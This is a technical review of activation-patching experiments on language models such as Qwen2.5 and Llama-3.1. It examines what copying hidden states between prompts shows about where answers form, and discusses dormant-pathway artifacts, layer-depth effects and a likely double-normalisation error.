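Copying a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two components, A and B. If either one is enough to produce the answer, restoring A repairs a failing run, but corrupting A in a successful run has no effect because B still works. If the model needs both, corrupting A breaks the answer, but restoring A alone does not repair a failing run. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends testing in both directions.

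These experiments copy states only from the original view into the placeholder view. They support Yu's description of the decision-token state as a control point for the answer, but they don't show that the model needs this state to answer as it does.

Copying placeholder states into original prompts would also help explain the lexical gap. Suppose again that the original view gives "no" and the placeholder view "yes". If the placeholder state contains a clear "yes", it should usually turn the original run's "no" into "yes", as donors with a different answer did in 82.5% of cases. If it contains no clear answer, the remaining layers might recover "no" from the original wording. The existing patches can't distinguish these cases because they overwrite the placeholder state.

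### The dispute over dormant pathways

A patch can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model never normally uses. This concern arose with subspace patching, which copies only part of a state. For a direction v of length 1, the patch changes the recipient's state to

h_recipient + (v · h_donor − v · h_recipient) v

and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was. Researchers use this to look for the particular direction that carries a piece of information.

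Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden numbers. For an input x, the hidden state is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × (first number) + 2 × (second number) + 1 × (third number) = x

The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries x to the output.

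If the donor input is 5 and the recipient input is 1, patching along the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally changes the recipient's state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using the variation in the first number to switch on the second. The third number, which actually carries x, stays at 1, so the patch only appears to have found where the network stores x.

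Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to carry the order of the two names, and another in the hidden state at the last token. For each patch they measured how much of the model's preference for the right name it removed on average (values above 100% mean that the preference reversed), and how often the model switched to the wrong name:

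| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feed-forward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part that can't reach the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the last-token hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The whole last-token hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, replacing one direction had a clear effect, but replacing everything did not shift the result the expected way. At the last token, replacing the whole state worked about as well as replacing one direction.

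Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" for such cases and regard them as facts about how networks represent information. They show that even the third number in the three-number network fails the check that Makelov and colleagues use to detect a dormant pathway. The check removes the part of a direction that can't affect the output and then repeats the patch. For the third number, this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Wu and colleagues also argue that switching 4.2% of answers is effectively a null result. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They argue that several components in GPT-2 usually contribute to an answer, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

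The criticism of the check is sound, and Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the roles of the three numbers depend on the choice of axes. But the contrast between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole activation doesn't rely on that check. It is good evidence that the trained direction had an effect the whole layer doesn't normally have.

### Why copying the whole state is safer

Yu's patch copies the entire vector, which avoids most of this problem. In the three-number network, copying the whole state replaces (1, 0, 1) with (5, 0, 5). The dormant number stays at zero, and the third number changes the output, as it would for a real input of 5.

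A copied whole state is within the natural range because the model itself produced it, but a state mixed from parts of two others can fall outside that range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, a point that combines one coordinate from each of two states can lie √2 × r from the center, outside the disc. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways.

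The patch's position also helps, because every layer adds its output at the last token to the same running sum, and replacing that sum replaces everything computed there so far. Makelov and colleagues call this sum a full bottleneck, since no information from earlier components at that position can bypass the patch. A feed-forward layer is not a full bottleneck, because the running sum also passes around it.

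In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added artificial pathways to four language models, including Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways were inactive on all the benchmark prompts. Liu and Chen then trained directions to switch the model between "he" and "she". For the three kinds of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful patches got most of their effect from the artificial pathway.

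They also examined the models without added pathways. After each successful patch, they forced the later feed-forward neurons back into the range seen on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference disappeared. In all four models, no successful full-state patch lost more than a typical preference this way. One of their patches in Qwen2.5-7B was at the last token in layer 20 of 28, close to where Yu patched the instruction-tuned version.

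This is reassuring, but the check rarely detects unusual combinations of neurons when each neuron stays within its normal range. In models with artificial pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of these cases, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their normal range. It also covered only feed-forward neurons at the last position, not attention.

The donor and recipient prompts in Liu and Chen's tests differed in a single feature, such as whether a noun was singular or plural. Their result is therefore more relevant to the matched patches on CLadder than to patches from other items. A state from another item is natural, but the remaining layers combine it with earlier positions that describe a different story. This mismatch may partly explain why patching in a state from a donor with a different answer failed to produce that answer on 17.5% of items. Another possible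 reason is that the remaining layers still take part of the answer from the recipient's prompt.

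## At which layer and position does the answer appear?

A patch just below the output almost always succeeds, because few layers remain to bring in information from the recipient's prompt. High agreement at one late layer is therefore weak evidence of where a model arrives at its answer. The depth at which agreement starts to rise is more useful, as is whether states at other positions have the same effect.

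### Both ends of the curve are known in advance

Repeating the patch at every layer shows how patch agreement changes with depth. At depth 0, the state at the decision token is the vector for the prompt's last token. Both views end with the same token, so the patch replaces this vector with an identical one, and agreement is the same as without a patch.

At depth 1, only the final normalisation and the output matrix W remain:

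patched scores = W · norm(original state) = original scores

The patched run must therefore give the original view's answer on every item, however the model works, so an agreement of 1 at the last layer confirms only that the code is correct.

Between these ends, the curve rises at the depth where the decision-token state starts to determine the answer without further information from the prompt. Two models can both reach 0.97 at depth 0.8 even if this state already determined the answer at depth 0.5 in one model and only at 0.75 in the other.

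### Llama settles earlier than Qwen

Yu patched at three depths. The first column of figures repeats the unpatched agreement derived from the published standard errors:

| Model | No patch (derived) | Depth 0.6 | Depth 0.8 | Depth 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.845 | 0.970 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 1.000 |

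For Qwen2.5-7B, 0.845 is not a strong result, because the comparison figure is 0.86. At depth 0.6, about layer 17 of 28, the patch had no net effect on agreement and added one correct answer in 200, though it may have changed some answers in each direction. By layer 22 the same patch removed most of the disagreements, so the answer becomes transferable between layers 17 and 22.

On Qwen2.5-14B, the patch at depth 0.6 removed about 10 of 29 disagreements. The baseline is approximate, so this is only tentative evidence that part of the answer is present by that depth. On Llama, the patch at depth 0.6 removed about 48 of 52 disagreements, as many as at 0.8. Yu describes agreement as peaking at depth 0.8, which fits the two Qwen models but not Llama.

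Paired training doesn't seem to have moved the transition in Qwen2.5-7B. In the trained model, agreement was 0.920 at depth 0.6, the same as without a patch, and 1.000 at depth 0.8. The task may matter more, since in a test with only 20 questions about colored objects, the patch on Qwen2.5-7B worked best at depths beyond 0.8. Patching at every layer would locate the transition much more precisely and would take little compute for models of this size.

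### Why does agreement fall at the last layer?

The agreement of 0.635 for Qwen2.5-7B at depth 1.0 should be impossible. It is lower than the agreement without any patch, so the patch must have created disagreement on at least about 45 items where the two views had agreed. The accuracies are close despite this, with 118 items right in the patched run and 123 in the original view, but the two disagreed on 73 items. The patched run must therefore have missed 39 items that the original view got right and corrected 34 that it got wrong.

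Yu doesn't explain the figure. One plausible cause, inferred here, is that the patched state went through the final normalisation twice. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, report this error in an earlier version of their work. Common software returns a list of hidden states in which only the last entry has already been through the final normalisation. If a researcher records that entry and writes it back into the last layer, the model normalises it again. This error would not affect patches at depths 0.6 and 0.8, which fits the pattern in the table.

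The second normalisation is harmful because the operation does more than rescale the vector. In Qwen and Llama models it also multiplies each component by a learned weight:

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

Here g is the list of weights, ⊙ means multiplication component by component, and rms(h) is the root mean square of the components of h. Applying it twice gives

norm(norm(h)) = g² ⊙ h / rms(g ⊙ h)

If all the weights are equal, normalising twice gives the same vector as normalising once. Otherwise, components with large weights count too much. For example, take h = (1, 1) and g = (2, 0.5), and let the model's preference for "yes" be the first normalised component minus five times the second. Normalising once gives (2, 0.5) and a preference of −0.5, so the answer is "no". Normalising twice gives about (2.74, 0.17) and a preference of 1.9, so the answer becomes "yes".

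Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect of normalising twice on 50 factual questions per model. The recorded state gave the model's own top token in 96% to 100% of cases when normalised once, but in 16% to 88% when normalised twice, including 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72% for Llama-3.1-8B. The error had contributed to their earlier false conclusion that strengthening the right answer in the final state almost never changed what Qwen2.5-3B chose. In the corrected study, it changed the choice in 90.7% of failures. That study also used different prompts and selected items differently, so the error may not account for the whole difference.

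The 64% is close to Yu's 0.635, but this is probably a coincidence, because one figure counts the top token in the whole vocabulary and the other a choice between two words. Llama is evidence against double normalisation as the explanation. Double normalisation distorts Llama's output too, yet its agreement at depth 1.0 was perfect before training. The distortion may happen not to change the difference between "yes" and "no" in that model.

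A mistake in numbering the layers could also be the cause. If the donor state came from one layer too early, the patch would lack the last layer's contribution, which could matter a lot at the output and very little at depth 0.8. Rounding is an unlikely cause. It can produce exact ties between tokens, and ties explained every remaining mismatch in Ruscio and Thompson's runs on newer Qwen models, but they would be unlikely to affect 73 of 200 items. After paired training, agreement at depth 1.0 was 0.985 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.925 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.980 for Llama, so the problem isn't limited to one model.

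Neither mistake would change the results at depth 0.8 much. But if Yu computed the final-layer logit lens from the same list of states, the reported lens disagreement would be based on a distorted output rather than the model's actual output. Comparing the lens probabilities with the model's output probabilities would show whether this happened.

### A number first, then a day of the week

Questions with more than two possible answers can show what a state contains before the answer is complete. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and copied the whole state at the last position into a question with a different day and number. If the recipient asks for four days after Thursday, each possible reply points to different content:

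| Reply after the patch | Calculation | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday + 4 | Nothing that changed the answer |
| Saturday | Thursday + 2 | The number |
| Friday | Monday + 4 | The starting day |
| Wednesday | Monday + 2 | The result |

At layer 15 of 32, the patch transferred the number in 81% of cases, so the model gave the answer in the "Saturday" row. From about layer 18, the patch transferred the result. The starting day never transferred cleanly on its own, because the number is already at the last position when the day reaches it.

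Layer 18 is at depth 0.56, just before the depth at which Yu's patch already worked on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The tasks differ greatly, so the similar depths may be a coincidence.

At layer 18, the answer is still a number rather than a day or month. For "six months after August", Feucht and colleagues found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn this into February. They trained small subspaces of the state to carry the result, then copied that part of the state from questions about months into plain addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases the model produced the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and it never produced a month. The circular arrangement of days and months that the model uses elsewhere became visible at the last position only in layers 22 to 25.

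A patch can therefore transfer an answer that the state doesn't yet contain in its final form, because the remaining layers complete the calculation the same way for donor and recipient. Llama's state at depth 0.6 on CLadder may likewise hold some quantity that later layers convert into "yes" or "no", and patch agreement would be just as high as if it held the answer itself.

Some of the model's mistakes come from converting the sum into a month. It often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. This is a clear example of misaligned read-out, since the model computes the right number but gives the wrong month.

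Trained subspaces can activate dormant pathways, so these transfers need support from other tests. Two results provide some support: the whole-state patches show the same timing, and switching off just 28 neurons in layer 18 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. But the study covers only one model, and the match between weekdays and numbers was imperfect.

Factual questions give weaker evidence of the same kind. Ruscio and Thompson examined questions on which eight models produced a wrong first token. In 23% to 42% of these failures, the logit lens at depths between 0.4 and 0.9 ranked the right token above up to eight wrong answers to the same type of question. A trained probe did so in 27% to 31%, and a control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%. The right answer was readable in the middle of the network more often than chance would explain, but the final state gave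 another token a higher score.

### The option first, then its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to choose an option and then produce its letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using four-choice school science questions, they trained probes to identify the winning option from the models' states at several positions after the last option.

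On ordinary prompts such a probe is ambiguous, because the first option is always A and the second always B. It could have learned either the option's place in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters, left the options in the same order, and scored the existing probes against both labels:

| Position of the state | Place of the winning option | Letter of the winning option |
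|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Readable in the middle layers | Not readable at any layer |
| Just before the answer | Not readable in the late layers | Almost always readable in the late layers |

This is good evidence that the models choose the content soon after they have processed all the options, and attach the letter later.

Wong and colleagues used activation patching to replace only the part of the state that the probe uses. Patching at the line break after the last option had almost no effect on the letter's score, but patching at the opening bracket just before the answer had a large effect. They conclude that the early signal doesn't itself control the reply. But the patch at the line break didn't change the states of the individual options, which later layers could still use.

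In another experiment, they swapped the letters or contents of two options and then copied the complete states at the line breaks after those options, matching them by content. This restored between 70% and 102% of the original letter's advantage. The states after individual options therefore affect the reply and apparently already contain some information about the letter, so the two stages are less sharply divided than the probes suggest.

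Wiegreffe and colleagues, whose work Wong and colleagues build on, patched only the last position and traced the answer letter to attention heads in the middle layers. Patching only there can miss a choice the model has already made, and a late patch on CRASS would have the same limitation. If that patch succeeded, it could have repaired either a wrong choice of option or a failure to link the right option to its token. Also patching just after the last option would help distinguish the two.

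### Facts that are ready long before the answer

The information an answer depends on can be complete at another position before the answer appears at the decision token. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the states at the name's token positions from a given layer onward and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Over 2,000 prompts per model, that layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, or relative depths of 0.14 and 0.22.

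They then looked for the smallest set of layers that could build up this fact at the name's positions. To rule a layer out, they gave it the states of a different person, such as Bill Gates, and checked that the model still answered "German". In 80% of cases for Llama and 83% for Qwen3, they found a second set of layers that also worked. This second set finished much later, at layer 13.9 on average for Llama and 18.1 for Qwen3.

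Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that a model may never use the alternatives in an ordinary run. Still, the alternatives are a reason not to treat a successful patch as evidence that a model has only one place or route for an answer.

The finished state at the name wasn't always enough, either. When the researchers kept it but replaced the name's earlier states with those of another person, Llama gave the wrong answer in 45% of cases and Qwen3 in 56%. Later positions had evidently used the name's earlier states as well.

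These results suggest that renaming could cause errors on CRASS at the replaced word, in the early layers. In the question about a dropped glass, the model probably retrieves the fragility of glass there, which it can't do from X1. A late patch at the decision token could restore the answer without revealing this loss. Patching the early layers at the positions of the replaced word would test for it.

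### Changes located after the text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared positions by patching activations between versions of a model from different stages of training. Both versions ran on the same prompt, so the results concern changes in weights rather than wording. The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. In six base models and their post-trained versions, probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. A general preference for answering "human" can't reverse the ranking.

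Post-training made the answers worse on average, reducing the separation d′ between the two classes by 0.34. Two of the models had published checkpoints from each training stage, and in both the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock copied states between these checkpoints, either at the positions of the text or at the positions after it, which hold the question and the cue for the answer. From the middle layers on, only copying the states after the text transferred the change. In earlier layers, the states of the text contributed in one of the two models.

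In a second task, with public data, models judged whether statements were true, including negated ones. Post-training improved the answers of several base models, although probes could already recover the truth almost perfectly in every model. By the middle layers, the improvement was again in the states at positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, and strongly in one.

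Part of this pattern follows from the architecture, because a text can affect the answer only through later positions that draw on it, and more of that transfer has already happened when the swap is made at a deeper layer. The more informative finding is that the transfer was largely complete by the middle layers, well before the depth of 0.8 at which Yu's patches worked best on Qwen.

The layers where a change can be copied also differ from the layers where it originates. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and traced the authorship change to weights in the early layers and the improvement on negated statements to weights in the middle layers. In a separate training experiment, adding 2,000 labeled authorship judgments changed the models' answers but had little effect on probe results at the text positions. This fits Laubrock's view that post-training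 mainly changes how a model uses what it represents.

One could make the same comparison of positions between the two wordings of a CLadder item. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the decision-token state at depth 0.6 had no net effect. If copying the states of the whole question at that depth did transfer the original answer, the information needed for that answer would already be present, but spread over other positions and not yet moved to the decision token.

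## Do copied states carry answers between prompts in other studies?

Questions with many possible answers are a stricter test of patching than CLadder's yes/no items, because a donor and a recipient rarely share an answer by chance. Ruscio and Thompson used such questions to study facts that a model gets right in one prompt format and wrong in another.

### One fact in four formats

The questions come from PopQA and ask for simple facts, such as where a person was born. Ruscio and Thompson used four formats. One began with an instruction to give a short factual answer and labeled the parts "Question:" and "Answer:". The others dropped the instruction and ended in "A:", "Answer:" or "The answer is". Three worked examples in the same format preceded each question. The question was worded the same way in every format, so no format left out a fact that another supplied, whereas the placeholders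 on CRASS may leave out such facts.

They looked for pairs of prompts that asked the same question in two formats, where one format led to the right answer and the other failed. A format failed if some other word or number outscored the first token of the right answer. For eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions yielded 18 to 45 such pairs per model. A longer search found 60 pairs for each of five Qwen3 models.

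Whether a prompt succeeds depends on its selection margin:

selection margin = z_answer − z_alternative

Here the alternative is the highest-scoring wrong token, and a negative margin means failure. The answer's own score is a product of two factors:

z_answer = support × |w|, where support = h · w / |w|

The vector h is the normalised final state, and w is the answer token's weight vector in the output matrix. Since |w| is the same for every prompt, only the support can change with the format.

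Suppose |w| is 3 and the correct answer's support is 4, so it scores 12, while the alternative scores 14. If the model's correct answers typically have a support of 5, raising the support to that level lifts the correct answer's score to 15. The alternative's score also rises if its weights point partly the same way. If it rises by 0.5 to 14.5, the correct answer now scores higher, but if it rises by 1.5 to 15.5, the alternative still does.

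Ruscio and Thompson made this edit on every failure in the standard format, using the median support of each model's successes. It put the right token first in 83% to 92% of cases in the eight models, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. They acknowledge that this doesn't reveal the cause of the errors. The edit uses the right answer, and a large enough push would put almost any token first. The result does show that an ordinary amount of support is usually enough, though in the smallest Qwen3 model it worked for only 47% of failures.

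### Copying from the format that works

The paired formats show whether a better prompt can supply the missing support. Ruscio and Thompson recorded the last-position state three quarters of the way through the network in the successful prompt, copied it into the failing one and ran the remaining layers. In separate runs they left that state alone and replaced only what the feed-forward parts, or only what attention, added at that position in the last quarter of the layers. Each cell gives the percentage of failing prompts in which the right token then came first, with a donor about the same question and with a donor about a different one:

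| Model | Pairs | Whole state (same / different) | Feed-forward outputs (same / different) | Attention outputs (same / different) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 88.9 / 2.2 | 64.4 / 8.9 | 24.4 / 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28 | 75.0 / 0.0 | 50.0 / 3.6 | 46.4 / 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31 | 83.9 / 0.0 | 61.3 / 9.7 | 35.5 / 35.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22 | 86.4 / 0.0 | 59.1 / 4.5 | 31.8 / 22.7 |
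| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 55.6 / 5.6 | 55.6 / 0.0 | 55.6 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 25 | 80.0 / 12.0 | 84.0 / 0.0 | 64.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 80.0 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 | 45.0 / 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 61.8 / 5.9 | 35.3 / 32.4 |

Every figure would be zero without a patch, because the pairs include only failures. This makes the whole-state results easier to interpret than patch agreement on CLadder, where most items already agreed before patching. The samples are small, and for Qwen2.5-3B the difference between the two donors narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple tests. The Qwen3 models show the same pattern, with 67% to 90% when the donor is the same question and 0% to 23% when it is a different one.

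Ruscio and Thompson's control doesn't quite establish their conclusion that the copied support is specific to the fact. A donor about a different question will usually have a different answer, so a patch that only copies the donor's answer would fail for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would use another question with the same answer, such as one about a second person born in the same city. On CLadder, donors of that kind worked as well as the item's own state. The transfers do show that the state can carry one particular answer out of thousands, which is far more information than a yes or no.

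### Is it the fact that fails, or the format?

The attention results suggest that some of the failures have little to do with the fact being asked about. In the Llama and Mistral models, attention outputs from a different question repaired 22% to 36% of the failing prompts, in most cases nearly as many as outputs from the same question did. Outputs from a different question can't have supplied the right answer. More likely, late attention in the failing format was favoring a wrong token, and replacing its output with one from a working format removed that effect.

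This is possible because a reply that starts with "The" or "He" counts as a failure even if the right answer follows. In the standard format, at least 94% of the correct replies began with an accepted answer, but openings like "The" or "He" may be more common in the formats without an instruction.

Results from other layers fit the same explanation. Replacing the attention and feed-forward outputs at the last position in an early band of layers repaired 21% to 45% of the failures in the eight main models. Little information about the answer has probably reached that position by these layers, but they do process the end of the prompt, which differs between formats. Patching in early-layer outputs from a different question would show how much of the repair comes from format alone.

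Replacing a middle band of components repaired 39% to 74%, and replacing the same number scattered at random across all depths repaired 43% to 80%. Ruscio and Thompson earlier placed the effect in the late layers but have withdrawn that claim. They also note that the scattered replacement is hard to compare with the others because it changes how much of the network can still respond to the patch.

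They also tried copying the whole state at the layer where the logit lens scored the right token highest. This worked no better, within the margin of error, than copying it at another layer between depths 0.4 and 0.9. The test is rough because, for failing prompts outside the standard format, they used the middle of that range instead of a measured peak.

Removing the direction that the lens reads lowered the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Part of that drop would occur even if no later layer used the removed component, because a component along the answer's direction stays in the running sum and reaches the output.

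Failures were also no easier to repair when the lens could find the right token. Ruscio and Thompson paired these failures with others of similar margin in which the lens couldn't find it. Raising the support repaired the failures with a readable answer 7 to 16 points less often, a clear difference in five of the eight models.

### A right first token and a wrong answer

When Ruscio and Thompson raised the support while the model was generating text, the right first token appeared in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 31% to 38%.

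Many answers take several tokens, and the edit affects only the first because the later ones depend on new hidden states. The first token may also fit several answers. For example, "San" can begin both "San Diego" and "San Francisco". In the Qwen3 models, generation with the edit still gave a correct full answer in 21% to 37% of failures, compared with 1.5% to 5.0% without the edit under the same restriction on the first token.

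These figures come from edits to the final state. For the transfers between formats, the researchers scored only the first token, so we don't know how many would have ended in a correct answer. A copied state might do better, because it can contain more of what the model had prepared on the successful prompt than one token's direction does. Letting the model continue after the patch would test this. On CLadder, the first token is the whole answer, so scoring it is enough.

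### Commonsense donors for anti-commonsense questions

Ding and Zhang used patching to support their claim that a model holds the right causal answer but fails to express it. They took 42 anti-commonsense CLADDER items that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. The donors came from 41 commonsense items that it had answered correctly, and in 40 of the 42 pairs the donor had the same type of causal graph. They then replaced the last-position state at layer 27, which they describe as the last block:

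| State put into the wrongly answered item | Correct afterward, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Its own | 0 |
| Its own plus the average donor-recipient difference | 8 |
| A random other item's | 13 |
| The matched commonsense donor's | 24 |

The last row shows the reported rise in accuracy from 0 to 0.571. When the model has a yes/no item wrong, any change of answer corrects it, so this score is the share of answers that flipped. Its 95% interval, 0.429 to 0.714, includes 0.5, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

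A commonsense donor's story also concerns other things, so it contains no evidence that smoking prevents cancer in the recipient's story. The donor can still supply an answer. If the patch replaces the output of the last block, it is a patch at depth 1, and the patched reply must be the donor's own. The result would then mean that 24 donors happened to have the answer their recipient needed. The donors' answers would show whether this happened, but Ding and Zhang don't report them.

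The random donors aren't a neutral baseline. In a separate run on all 80 anti-commonsense items, the model answered "yes" to 54, the right answer was "yes" for 38, and the model was correct on 40, so it gave 28 wrong "yes" replies and 12 wrong "no" replies. A patch that always produced "yes" would correct only those 12, or 30% of the errors, close to the 31% that the random donors corrected. Ding and Zhang attribute the 31% to a mild leaning toward "yes". The matched donors could have scored higher just by including more items with the answer "no".

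They also take the weak result of the average difference as a sign that the useful content is specific to each item. But adding the same vector to every item tends to push them all toward the same word, so it can correct only one of the two kinds of error. Copying a state that carried only the donor's verdict would also work better than adding the average difference.

Ding and Zhang found the main direction in which the states of a question and its reversal differ. Setting each item's component along this direction to a chosen value had almost no effect on the answers. Accuracy stayed between 0.487 and 0.512, and the number of "yes" replies to the anti-commonsense items rose by at most three. Deleting the direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions. Ding and Zhang read this as evidence that the model uses the direction, but deleting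 the main difference between two states this close to the output is bound to make their outputs more alike.

### Copying the question instead of the answer

A patch at an earlier layer can transfer something other than an answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied tasks in which a model must find an item in a text, such as the city in a story. They copied the last-position state between prompts that differed in both the story and the question.

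Suppose that the donor asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the recipient asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the outcome depended on the layer of the patch:

| Layer of the patch | Reply | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | Bob | Nothing that changed the answer |
| Layers 15 to 16 | Paris | The question |
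| After layer 27 | Valencia | The answer |

In the middle case, the model applied the donor's question to the recipient's story as accurately as it normally did the task. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. They found it in 98 of 106 combinations of task and model, across 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The main exception was an abstract pattern-copying task in the large models. Their analysis included only tasks that a model already solved with more than 70% accuracy.

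The effect also held when the state was copied from a prompt with the question before the story into one with the question after it. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than a late patch can give, because the remaining layers still had to look up the answer in the recipient's text.

One test used prompts containing distracting text that made models produce an irrelevant word. Copying states from a single trusted prompt into the runs on these prompts raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410M and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B.

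These results suggest another explanation for why the patch at depth 0.6 in Qwen2.5-7B had no net effect on agreement between the two CLadder views. The state at that depth may already contain the question, and copying it between views would change nothing because both have the same question. Patching in states from other items could test this. For example, the donor's question could be whether ringing is more likely, and the recipient could be the alarm item, whose question is whether ringing is less likely. The patch should reverse the answer if the state carries the question and the percentages still come from the recipient's prompt.

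### Can a single attention head carry an operation?

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested individual attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, which are much smaller than a whole state. The study covers arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a head has a particular role. The head may be necessary, so that switching it off harms one kind of task more than others. Its output may be decodable, so that a probe can identify the task from it. Restoring the head's original output in the same prompt may repair the damage. Finally, copying the output into a prompt that asks for a different operation may make the model perform the donor's operation. Questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B passed the first three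 tests but not the last:

| Evidence | What was done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Five selected heads switched off | Log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875, and by at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | Task type read from selected heads | 77% to 91% accuracy across the task types |
| Repair | Leading head restored at the prompt's positions | 82% of the damage from switching it off repaired |
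| Transfer | Leading head copied from "hours after" to "hours before" | Log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209 |

A rise of 1.209 multiplies the probability of the donor's answer by 3.4, which would look like a success without a control. In the same-computation control, the donor and recipient ask for the same operation but differ in other details, so the patch should do very little if the head carries only the operation. Instead, it raised the score of the donor's answer by 1.338, multiplying its probability by 3.8. Scores for implausible answers in the right format also rose, so the patch carried much of the donor prompt's content rather than the instruction to add.

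This is less surprising given that the head is in the first layer, where the only input to attention is the vectors of the prompt's tokens. Copying the head's output at every position therefore amounts to mixing some of the donor's words into the recipient.

Quirke uses a second control, the same-answer control, to separate an operation from an answer. Its two prompts ask for different operations but have the same answer. On comparison questions in Mistral-7B, copying five heads from a prompt with the opposite relation lowered the share of right answers from 73.0% to 64.5%. The same-answer control lowered it more, from 72.5% to 60.0%, so the patch did general damage. Other heads had almost no effect. One head that repaired essentially all of its own damage on date questions in Mistral changed the donor's answer by only 0.001.

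By these standards, the matched patch on CLadder is ambiguous because the two views share the computation and the right answer. Yu's donors came from other items, which separated the answer from the item's story but not from the operation the question requires.

Quirke acknowledges that the negative result is narrow in scope. The full transfer test covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 questions per task, and lacks a positive control for the same kind of patch. Adding a known task direction to Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but the same direction never overrode an explicit opposite instruction. In a tiny model that Quirke trained to add and subtract, a copied direction overrode the instruction (94%, against 33% for the best random control), but only one of three training runs produced a model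 with a compact state to copy.

Request-patching shows that replacing the whole state can override an explicit question in ordinary language models. Overriding it by patching a single head is harder, because the recipient's other heads still process the original instruction. The two findings are therefore compatible, because an operation may transfer between prompts when the whole state is copied but not when any one head is.

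Even where a state transfers between prompts, the attention heads that produce it may differ. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found late heads that helped produce a city's name only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco. Quirke cites a 2026 study by Opiełka and colleagues in which the heads that drove a task were mostly not the ones that represented it the same way across formats. A successful state transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same components for both wordings.

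### Renamed objects outside causal questions

Yu also tried the original-to-placeholder patch on two tasks from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. In one, the model works out the order of several objects from clues, and in the other it answers questions about the colors of objects. These tasks suit the method better than CRASS does, because the text states the relevant facts and an object's name shouldn't affect the answer.

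On the ordering task, patching Qwen2.5-7B at depth 0.8 raised accuracy on the placeholder view from 63% to 77% of 100 items. Patch agreement was 0.89, which is lower than on CLadder and hard to interpret without the agreement before the patch. Given accuracies of 74% on the original view in the main evaluation and 63% on the placeholder view, agreement could have been as high as 0.89 before the patch too. The gain in accuracy is firmer evidence because the patch must have changed at least 14 answers.

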